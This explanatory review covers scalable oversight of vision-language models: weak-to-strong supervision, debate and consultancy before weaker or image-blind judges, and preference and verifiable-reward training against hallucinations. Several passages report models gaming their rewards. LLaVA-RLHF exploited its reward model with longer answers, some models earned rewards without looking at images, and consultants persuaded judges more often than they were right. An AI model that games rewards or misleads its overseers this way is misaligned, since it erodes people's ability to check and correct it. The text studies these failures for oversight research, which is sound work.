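A more serious limit is that the student's performance depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. If AlexNet's mistakes look random to the student, the student cannot easily learn them, so it learns the correct labels instead. Burns and colleagues tested this separately with artificial labels, some with mistakes that the student could reproduce perfectly and others with random ones, and found that the structure of the mistakes mattered a great deal. They expect future models to be very good at imitating human supervisors. A capable student might well learn to count only what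 is in plain view, as the ten workers did with the suitcase.

Their weakest results came from training reward models, the task closest to a judge's work. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or select among its outputs. On standard language tasks, a model in the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On reward modelling the student recovered much less, and no method they tried came close to closing the gap.

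### Debating college-level questions with pictures

The students in these experiments did not have to justify their answers. Kenton and colleagues returned to debate, now with models that could argue in words, and included images in one of their nine tasks. That task used MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and pictures. They kept 2,035 questions that came with a reference explanation, reduced the options for each to the correct answer and one random wrong answer, and sampled 128 questions. The judge, the debaters and the consultant all received the image.

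A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. The model drafts four versions of each argument and submits the one it rates most persuasive. The model may reason privately beforehand, but the judge reads only the submitted argument. After the last round, the judge picks an answer without explaining the choice.

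With assigned roles, the experimenter decides which answer each model defends. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, does the same, and its opponent has to argue for the other answer. For both open formats, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned-role arguments in which a model happened to be defending its own choice, instead of generating new ones.

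Debate with assigned roles made no statistically significant difference on MMMU compared with the judge answering alone (p = 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if debate had no effect). The comparison with consultancy is less clear because consultancy is described as significantly worse than the other methods on MMMU in the main text, but MMMU is listed in an appendix as the exception to the low p-values for debate against consultancy. With only 128 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about seven or eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

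The results with open roles are more informative because they include cases where a model argues sincerely for a wrong answer. On MMMU, the model chose the correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 88% on text tasks with a hidden article and 84% on other text tasks. Judges' overall accuracy on MMMU was about the same after open debate as after open consultancy, but judges can make very different mistakes in the two settings even when their accuracy is equal.

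Across the tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected some correct ones. This difference can matter for training even when judges are equally accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 71 right. A judge who approves every answer is right 71 times, and so is a judge who rejects 14 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, the first judge rewards every answer equally, while the second gives a noisy signal that favours correct answers.

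Judges also did worse against a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer itself than against one that had been told to defend it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. On MMMU, another reason is probably that the judge and consultant were the same model, so they would often misread a diagram in the same way.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the study's four models that could process images, so it filled every role on MMMU. The judge therefore had the same ability and the same access to the image as the models it judged, and in that sense the task did not test scalable oversight. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about the text tasks on which Gemini Pro 1.5 judged its own debates with no article hidden, where debate made it less accurate than answering alone. The MMMU result is best read as a control,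 showing that a judge gains little from hearing equally capable models argue about an image it can already see. As a next step, Kenton and colleagues suggested giving the models access to different kinds of input. Adhikari and Lapata did this in 2025 with a judge that could not see the image.

### Weaker judges on text

The text tasks did have weaker judges, and debate helped them mainly when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. Without a hidden article, the results varied with the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. Better debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly when the article was hidden, presumably because the judge then depended more on what the debaters said.

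Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates on a logic task in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. This limits how much debate can compensate for an ability gap, since pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge can recognise it.

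Their experiments prompted models to debate but did not train them to do so. The models had also already been trained for honesty, which may have made them poor at arguing for wrong answers. For both reasons, results could differ with other models.

Text experiments published in 2026 found larger benefits for weaker judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which studies proposed solutions to code and logic problems, uses open consultancy as its baseline, so the consultant is not handicapped by having to defend answers it does not believe. The study scores judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

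| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points. The two smallest differences in the table are not statistically significant. In the three pairings that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Kenton and colleagues had found a trade-off between these two mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that the critic in the newer study could agree with a correct solution, while the opponent in open debate had to attack it.

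Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds were no better than one. If this also holds for images, a single independent criticism of an answer may help a judge about as much as a full debate, and it takes less work.

It is less clear which judges benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, summarise the results by saying that debate helped once the judge passed a certain level of capability. Their paper finds, more specifically, that the critic's advantage over the judge predicts the outcome, rather than the judge's raw ability. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic problems by itself and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the code problems and did not. But the tasks differ in difficulty,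 and five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from the models' general capability.

It is unclear whether such gains would last as models improve. The same paper cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the supervisor and the system it oversees, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

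## Human and AI feedback in training vision-language models, 2023–2026

Kenton and colleagues used judges' verdicts only to measure accuracy. Other researchers had been training vision-language models on such verdicts since 2023, mostly to reduce hallucinations (statements that the image does not support). A mistaken verdict does more harm in training than in a test, because the model learns from it. The labeller is the person or model that supplies verdicts for training. How much the labeller has to see depends on what the developers ask for.

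### Turning a choice into a training signal

Preference training starts with an image, a question and two answers, usually sampled from the vision-language model being trained. A labeller picks the better answer. With thousands of these choices, developers can train a reward model to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones. They usually assume that a labeller prefers an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the vision-language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

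Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, do without the separate reward model. They show that the model that best balances reward against drift satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

so the model's own probabilities imply a reward. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a question and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the formula for the labeller's choice gives the training loss:

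L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is the image and question, y_w is the answer the labeller chose, and y_l is the one the labeller rejected.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
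- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose a labeller prefers "five batteries" to "four batteries", and β is 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of "five" and halves that of "four", σ rises to 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.405. The pair then has less influence on further training, because the method gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

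The formula has no term for whether the chosen answer is true, so the same arithmetic would reinforce a mistaken choice of "four".

### Giving the reward model reference facts

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues present LLaVA-RLHF as the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowd workers compared two answers about an image and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000. The workers had to see the image well enough to notice mistakes in both answers, but they didn't have to know the right answer.

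The reward model also received the image, but it sometimes missed hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it text that people had already written about the image. For most images this was five captions, and for some questions it was three explanations of the right answer. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can use that mismatch to lower the score. They also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

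The model scored 1.8 on MMHal-Bench before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after the ordinary version and 2.1 after the version with added facts. The benchmark has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and higher scores are better. The comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

GPT-4 produced these ratings without seeing the images, because it could not take image input at the time. It relied on a human answer and a list of objects in the image. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 94% of the answers they checked, which came from two other models. But Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, judged it unreliable at detecting hallucinations on the same benchmark because the reference text left too much out, so they used human annotators instead. The annotators found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, compared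 with 70.8% for the original LLaVA. Feedback does not account for all of this modest gain, since LLaVA-RLHF had also been trained on better data beforehand.

Incomplete reference text is also a problem for the reward model, because five captions of the suitcase might well omit the battery behind the buckle.

### Correcting the wrong words

Comparing two long answers is difficult when each gets something right that the other gets wrong. In *RLHF-V*, annotators instead rewrote the wrong parts of a single answer. The corrected answer became the preferred answer, y_w, and the original became the rejected answer, y_l. The dataset has only about 1,400 answers, with an average of 64.4 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

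The two answers differ only where the annotator changed something, so the model learns mainly from those corrections. Yu and colleagues also gave each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one when calculating an answer's log probability, then divided by the total weight so that longer answers would not get higher scores.

They trained a model called Muffin this way and measured its hallucinations on two benchmarks. Object HalBench uses exhaustive object labels to count descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. For MHumanEval, people marked hallucinations of every kind in 146 answers. The hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench and from 74.7% to 55.5% on MHumanEval.

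Half of the reduction in the hallucination rate on MHumanEval came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQA v2, an older dataset, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without any corrections. The extra weight on corrected words contributed two percentage points, or about three of 146 answers. The corrections themselves had a larger effect than the weighting. A model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 ordinary comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF.

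The corrections also seem to have made the model less likely to report objects just because they are common in a scene, as many vision-language models do when they report a person in any image of a street. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated objects 9.2 percentage points more often in scenes where they are common, such as books in a living room, than across all images. The difference was 1.7 points for the model trained on corrections.

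Correcting an answer is harder for a labeller than comparing two answers. For example, a labeller may see that a clock does not show 11:20, and so reject that answer, but be unable to correct it because they cannot read the right time.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the human labeller with an openly available vision-language model and gave it an easier task. Another model splits an answer into separate factual claims and turns each into a yes/no question. The labeller sees the image and answers each question, and a claim counts as rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims. When two answers to the same original question have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer, y_w.

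Take an invented description of the suitcase: "There is a phone charger. Four loose batteries lie beside it. There is a pair of shoes. The batteries are fully charged." The third claim is false, and an X-ray cannot settle the fourth. The labeller might respond as follows:

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a phone charger? | 0.96 | 0.03 | No |
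| Do four loose batteries lie beside it? | 0.81 | 0.15 | No |
| Is there a pair of shoes? | 0.08 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Are the batteries fully charged? | 0.52 | 0.45 | No |

The description scores −1. A second description that makes only the first three claims also scores −1, so the two do not form a training pair and the model gets no signal that it should not have guessed about the charge. If the last two probabilities were swapped, the first description would score −2 and lose to the second. The labeller cannot answer "cannot tell", so what the model learns about an unverifiable claim depends on which answer the labeller rates as more likely.

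When an open model scored the parts of an answer separately, human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences, counting ties as agreement, compared with 66.7% when it scored whole answers. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench (%) | MHumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin 13B | RLHF-V, human corrections | 50.5 → 12.2 | 74.7 → 55.5 |
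| LLaVA 1.5 7B | RLAIF-V, larger model as labeller | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | RLAIF-V, own labels | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |

The last row is the most interesting for scalable oversight because OmniLMM improved with no better judge than itself. Checking one claim is presumably easier for a model than writing a whole description without a mistake. But a model that mistakes a lipstick for a battery when describing the suitcase may well make the same mistake when checking the description. More than a third of OmniLMM's answers on MHumanEval still contained a hallucination after training.

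None of these labellers was weaker than the model it trained, so the experiments don't show what happens when the labeller is weaker. LLaVA 1.5 was trained on labels from a 34-billion-parameter model that hallucinated far less than it did. The 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM was also more reliable than LLaVA 1.5. When it supplied the labels instead, their agreement with human judgments fell to 90.0%, and the trained model hallucinated in 33.0% of its descriptions rather than 20.6%.

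### How length and confidence enter the signal

Labellers may prefer longer answers because they tell them more. A reward model that cannot reliably detect hallucinations can still detect length, so it may learn to reward length itself. The model being trained then writes longer answers, and each additional claim may be false. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of ten-claim answers and 64% of twenty-claim answers contain at least one false claim.

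The ordinary version of LLaVA-RLHF probably learned to exploit its reward model. With the larger of two reward models, reinforcement learning raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 86.3 to 93.4, but the rating on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting the reward model with longer answers.

The bias can also favour short answers. A claim count like the one in *RLAIF-V* favours a description that says only "There is a phone charger", because it contains nothing to reject. Yu and colleagues therefore discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. They also took both answers from the same model with the same settings, so that style would not indicate which was better. When they used human-written answers as the preferred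 ones instead, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. They suspect the model had learned superficial differences in wording.

Human feedback can similarly favour confidence, since a precise answer looks more helpful than a vague one to a labeller who cannot check it. As an example of their model's helpfulness, Sun and colleagues give its answer that a photograph was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The reference answer, based on a "Welcome to Houston" sign, is only that it is an airport in Houston, which has more than one. The instructions asked labellers to value honesty about uncertainty, but a labeller who doesn't know Houston's airports has no reason to mark the precise answer down.

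### Later feedback datasets and caption rewards

Datasets of human feedback grew after these early experiments. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) includes *M-HalDetect*, which has 16,000 examples marked clause by clause, alongside LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 human comparisons, twelve times as many as LLaVA-RLHF had. They report that one 7-billion-parameter model improved by 19.5% in conversational ability and 60% in safety.

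Work on image descriptions in 2026 kept the claim-by-claim check but also rewarded completeness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that rewarding a caption with a single overall score can reduce hallucinations simply by making captions say less. *BalCapRL* (2026) uses two rewards:

precision = correct claims in the caption / all claims in the caption

recall = reference facts the caption covers / all reference facts

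A claim counts as correct only if a vision-language model can verify it from the image and a person could point to what it describes. The invented description of the suitcase would have a precision of 2/4, because nobody can point to a battery's charge. If a reference caption lists ten facts, including the charger and the four batteries, the description's recall is 2/10. A caption that mentions only the charger has perfect precision but a recall of 1/10. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same two measures to video. Recall penalizes a caption for omitting a fact only if the reference includes that fact.

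### Answers that a program can check

From 2025 onwards, much of the training on image questions did not use preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a question that has a known answer, and a program checks the model's answer against it. The simplest reward, as described in *HopChain* (2026), is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. The model usually answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. The image questions include geometry problems, charts, counting and reading text.

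This rule gives no extra reward for long or confident answers, but the checking program has to suit the task. For example, "7" and "7.0" are the same answer in arithmetic but different answers in a transcription. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which describes two models trained across many such tasks, warns that even a slight weakness in the reward for one skill can make the whole training run collapse.

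A program may be able to check an answer against a reference without a judge, but the reference may itself depend on the earlier judgment of someone who looked at the image and wrote it.

| Question | How a program checks the answer | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Which point is lowest in a computer-drawn plot? | Exact match | The program that drew the plot |
| Where is the search button in this screenshot? | Overlap between two boxes | The web page's code |
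| How many batteries are in this suitcase? | Match of numbers | Whoever labelled the X-ray |
| What is happening in this photograph? | No simple check | A person's or model's description |

The first two references do not depend on anyone's eyesight, but the third is only as reliable as the person who counted. The last question needs a judge even when a good reference exists, because a correct description can be worded differently from the reference. Some tasks fall in between, such as pointing at objects. *PointRL* (2026) trains models to do this, and its program has to accept any of the many correct positions on an object.

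Many developers therefore combine programs with model judges. *StructVRM* (2025) scores multiple-choice answers with a fixed rule and open-ended answers with a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the task more finely, scoring each answer on a list of criteria written for the question. If a criterion concerns a value such as a number, a time or a bounding box, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. For the remaining criteria, a language model judges the answer against a written reference.

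Yu and colleagues withheld the image from both language models because a judge that saw it might work out the right answer itself and give credit for something the response didn't contain. Their judge depends on its written reference for every fact about the image, whereas the blind judge that Adhikari and Lapata used in 2025 relied on the debaters' descriptions. Frontier models write the criteria, so their mistakes about the image can affect the reward.

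On three sets of training questions, this method beat checking only the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The differences are small, and Yu and colleagues picked each method's best saved version by its average on those same benchmarks.

### Rewards that a model can earn without looking

A model can also reach a correct final answer after making false statements about the image. Suppose it reports three batteries beside the charger and two behind the buckle, when there are four and one. It still answers "five" and gets full reward. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end credits every step equally, and proposes checking the steps that describe the image.

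Models can improve at image questions even if they train without images. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on text alone raised a model's score on MMMU, the college-level test that Kenton and colleagues used, by five points to 70%. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports an average score of 56.3% after training on visual questions with the images removed, compared with 55.8% with the images included. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on blank images also raised accuracy.

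Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of the improvement from training depends on seeing the images. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with grey images instead, and tested both versions with real diagrams. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose 23.8 points after training with real diagrams and 12.5 points after training with grey images. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. Learning the correct answer format does not explain these results, because the smaller model still got about half the gain from grey images on questions where it had given a readable answer before training.

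Longer training with real diagrams could make the model worse at locating points in plots. After 400 steps, two runs of the smaller model reached 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry test. On a separate task, which asked for the coordinates of a named point in two versions of a plot, the share of pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that such training did improve perception, but mainly in models that already had strong training in textual reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's score for locating named points rose by 3.5 points after training with real diagrams, but did not reliably rise after training with grey ones.

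Researchers then changed the questions so that a model would be unlikely to earn the reward without looking at the image. A program draws a plot, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming the point. In one plot the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in an otherwise identical plot it is at (6, −1), so the same question has different answers. VQA v2 also used pairs of images, but its answers came from people, while here they come from the program that draws the plot.

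Training still rewarded a correct answer in the right format, but its effect was very different. On plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had, accuracy at finding and reading the unnamed point rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of this gain. Keeping the images but adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

The skill carried over to other tasks with coordinates, but a computer-drawn plot is much simpler than an X-ray of a crowded suitcase. To get equally trustworthy answers for the suitcase, someone could pack it with a known number of batteries before scanning it. The packer would already know about the fifth battery, so the labeller would not have to find it in the image.

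## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image, 2025

Developers have trained vision-language models with judges that never receive the image, but such a judge usually has a trusted written reference to compare answers with. In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) removed the reference too. Their judge reads only what two debaters write about the image and then picks an answer. Adhikari and Lapata wanted to know whether a judge that cannot see the image can supervise models that can, and whether its verdicts are good enough to train them.

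### Debating only where two models disagree

The debaters are four openly available vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adhikari and Lapata chose them because they are similar in size but have different strengths. The Molmo models describe images in detail, for example, while Qwen2.5-VL reasons better. The judge is a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

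In earlier debates run by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter told at least one debater which answer to defend. Adhikari and Lapata object that this amounts to role-playing and becomes awkward when a question has more than two possible answers. They instead have every model answer every question alone. Each pair of models then debates only the questions on which their answers differ, called the pair's disagreement set, and each model defends the answer it gave.

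Four models make six pairs. The questions come from three benchmarks, without the questions that ask for a free-form answer:

| Benchmark | Questions | Kind of question | Accuracy of the four models (%) | Share on which a pair disagrees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,374 | Yes/no, on perception and everyday reasoning | 70.1–82.9 | 26–34 |
| MMMU | 847 | Multiple choice, college level | 38.4–46.8 | 54–63 |
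| MathVista | 540 | Multiple choice, mathematics with figures | 40.0–70.3 | 40–60 |

Debating sincere disagreements shows how persuasive a model is about the mistakes it really makes, which a developer needs to know to correct it. Those mistakes may differ from the ones an experimenter assigns to it. However, if both models give the same wrong answer, the question never reaches the judge.

### The umbrella question, step by step

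One of the examples is a photograph of people in a boat on a canal. The question is whether the blue umbrella is under the black umbrella, and the two models disagree. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Each model writes a description of the image. One description begins with a group of people in a white boat with a red outer deck. The other begins with a small red and white boat steering between brick walls and greenery.
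2. In round one, each debater lists observations that bear on the question, including the position, colour and size of the umbrellas, and argues from them to its answer. The prompts call these observations premises.
3. In round two, each debater reads the opponent's argument, picks out the points of disagreement and rebuts them with further observations.
4. The judge lists the premises from both sides and scores each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. It keeps only premises with a 3 on all three.
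5. The judge checks the remaining premises against the same debater's description of the image, explains which answer is more likely and gives its verdict. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an answer that neither debater defended.

The criteria come from research on what makes an argument good. A premise is relevant if it counts for or against the answer, acceptable if it makes sense and fits the debater's other premises, and credible if it gives plenty of detail. A judge can apply these criteria to a text without knowing whether it is true. If one debater writes that the blue umbrella is directly below the black one, and the other writes that it is further left and slightly higher, both premises could get full marks. Someone who could see the image would know where the blue umbrella is and whether "under" means sheltered by it or just lower in the picture.

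Rewarding an answer for its detail is risky. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that when the image doesn't settle the question, an answer that sounds informative can mislead even judges that receive the image.

A careful judge can at least catch debaters who contradict themselves, as these sometimes do. In another published example, the two Molmo models argue over a map that shades US states by number of hospital beds. In round one, the first debater claims that Georgia is darker than New Jersey, and its opponent claims the reverse. In round two they swap claims, but neither changes its answer. The opponent also argues that New Jersey probably has more beds because of its dense population, which is general knowledge, not an observation of the map. The judge is instructed to mark down inconsistent premises, but here that rule counts against both debaters.

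The prompts may be part of the problem. The round-two prompt ends with an instruction to respond for round one only, apparently left over from the earlier prompt. It also gives debaters no way to concede, so a debater that changes its mind about the map still has to defend its original answer.

### Accuracy after debate and consultancy

Adhikari and Lapata also ran consultancy on the same questions, again for two rounds, with each model in turn arguing for its own answer. The table compares each model's accuracy on its disagreement sets with the judge's, averaged across the benchmarks.

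| Model | Model alone (%) | Judge after consultancy (%) | Judge after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

The scores in the first column are low because they cover only questions on which another model disagreed. They average about 42%, roughly what picking at random between the two debaters' answers would give. The judge averages about 59% after debate, so it does much better than chance at choosing between answers about images it has never seen.

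The largest gain in the table is 28.6 points, for Molmo-7B-O. Each debate counts in both debaters' rows, and this row improved so much mainly because Molmo-7B-O's opponents gave better answers than it did and the judge could choose theirs. For anyone with access to both models, the more useful comparison is between debate and the better model alone. In the row for Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the four models, debate adds 5.5 points to the model's own accuracy, while consultancy, which involves no opponent, adds 4.9.

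Debate outperformed the individual models on these averages but not for every pair, although the abstract says it does so consistently. The paper reports that accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy for very unequal pairs, such as Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. The benefit was greatest on MMMU, where all four models are weak.

### Errors that both debaters share

The judge's accuracy on the disagreement set affects overall accuracy. For example, suppose models A and B answer 1,000 yes/no questions. They agree on 700, of which they get 560 right, and differ on the other 300. A is right on 150 of those, so it answers 710 correctly in total.

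A judge then hears debates on the 300 questions in the disagreement set and is right on 60% of them, or 180, which raises the total to 560 + 180 = 740. The ten-point improvement on the disagreement set raises overall accuracy by only three points. Both models gave the same wrong answer on the other 140 questions, so these were not debated, and even a perfect judge could raise the total only to 860.

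In general, if the models differ on D questions, the judge is right on a share p of them and A is right on a share a, then

questions gained over A = (p − a) × D

so debate helps only if the judge is right more often than the better model on the questions where the two differ. A judge that is right 60% of the time would cost questions if A were right on 70% of the set.

The published results for MME make it possible to estimate these quantities for real models. On a yes/no question, two models that differ cannot both be wrong. If you add up the two models' errors, you count each disagreement once and each shared error twice. Therefore

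shared errors = (errors of A + errors of B − disagreements) / 2

Qwen2.5-VL is right on 82.9% of the 2,374 questions, so it makes about 406 errors. LLaVA-OneVision is right on 74.6% and makes about 603. They disagree on 625 questions, so they are both wrong on about (406 + 603 − 625) / 2 = 192. The same arithmetic for all six pairs gives the following estimates, assuming that every answer was a clear yes or no:

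| Pair on MME (more accurate model first) | Disagreements | Both wrong | More accurate model right where they differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo-7B-D | 708 | 266 | 52 |
| Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-7B-O | 657 | 345 | 56 |
| LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo-7B-O | 805 | 254 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision | 625 | 192 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-D | 621 | 211 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-O | 670 | 223 | 73 |

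The last column shows why debate can reduce accuracy when the two models are unequal. A judge that is right 60% of the time would improve on the better model in the three pairs without Qwen2.5-VL. In the three pairs with it, taking Qwen2.5-VL's answer without a debate would work better. This requires knowing which model is better, but a few hundred questions with known answers would usually show that.

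The shared errors are a more basic problem for oversight. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision are both wrong on an estimated 192 questions, nearly twice the roughly 103 expected if they made their mistakes independently. This is presumably because the same images are hard for both and because models trained on similar data have similar language priors. The 192 questions make up nearly half of Qwen2.5-VL's errors, and even a perfect judge of debates between these two models could not correct any of them.

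This could get worse as models improve. Adhikari and Lapata observe that more accurate models disagree with each other less, which leaves fewer questions to debate. Whether the remaining errors are mostly shared will depend on how differently developers train their models. If both models miss the battery behind the belt buckle in the X-rayed suitcase, they both answer four and there is no debate. Assigning one model to argue for five would bring the question before the judge, but that means returning to role-playing and choosing which wrong answers to debate on thousands of questions that both models got right.

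### Winning more often than being right

A consultant that persuades the judge regardless of the truth is a poor source of training data, so Adhikari and Lapata compare how often each model wins with how often it is right. Model i's win rate over a disagreement set DS is

ω_i = (1 / |DS|) × Σ 1[the judge's answer to x = model i's answer to x]

The sum runs over the questions x in the set, |DS| is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. They call a model deceptive if its win rate is higher than its accuracy, and evasive if it fails to give sufficient arguments for its answers. "Deceptive" here doesn't imply intent, so a model that misread the picture of the umbrellas is deceptive if the judge believes such mistakes too often.

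In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right. In debate, the models' win rates were roughly in line with their accuracy and mostly rose with it. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, winning less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. None of the models was evasive.

Kenton and colleagues had found a similar result in consultancy when the consultant chose its own answer. But part of the contrast with debate follows from the format. On a yes/no question, exactly one debater is right and the judge must side with exactly one. If a debater wins ten more times than it should, its opponent must win ten fewer, so they cannot both be deceptive on the same set of questions. Consultants can all be deceptive on the same questions, because a judge who believed everybody would give every consultant a win rate of 100%.

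A win rate that matches accuracy also doesn't show that the judge can recognise the right answers. Suppose A is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions and wins 70 of the debates, but the judge's choice on each question is unrelated to who is right. On average, A will be right in 49 of the 70 debates it wins, and B in 9 of the 30 it wins. Both win rates match the models' accuracy, yet the judge is right only 58% of the time and would have scored 70% by always siding with A. A judge could get these results by noticing that A's writing is generally better.

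The figures for Qwen2.5-VL suggest that the judge did more than this. The judge scored 60.5% in that model's debates, while always siding with Qwen2.5-VL would have scored 55.0%. The extra 5.5 points must come from the details of individual debates or from the judge's own knowledge and reasoning.

### A blind judge that reasons well

The judge cannot see the image, but it has more than four times as many parameters as any debater, and its developers trained it to reason at length. It probably reasons better than the debaters and may also know more, which matters a great deal on college-level questions. The experiment therefore tests whether a capable model can supervise less capable models that have information it lacks. Scalable oversight is usually meant for the harder case in which the supervisor is also less capable.

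In the May 2025 preprint, Adhikari and Lapata described weaker models supervising stronger ones. In the published abstract, they more accurately describe blind models supervising sighted ones, but they still call the judges weaker in the conclusion.

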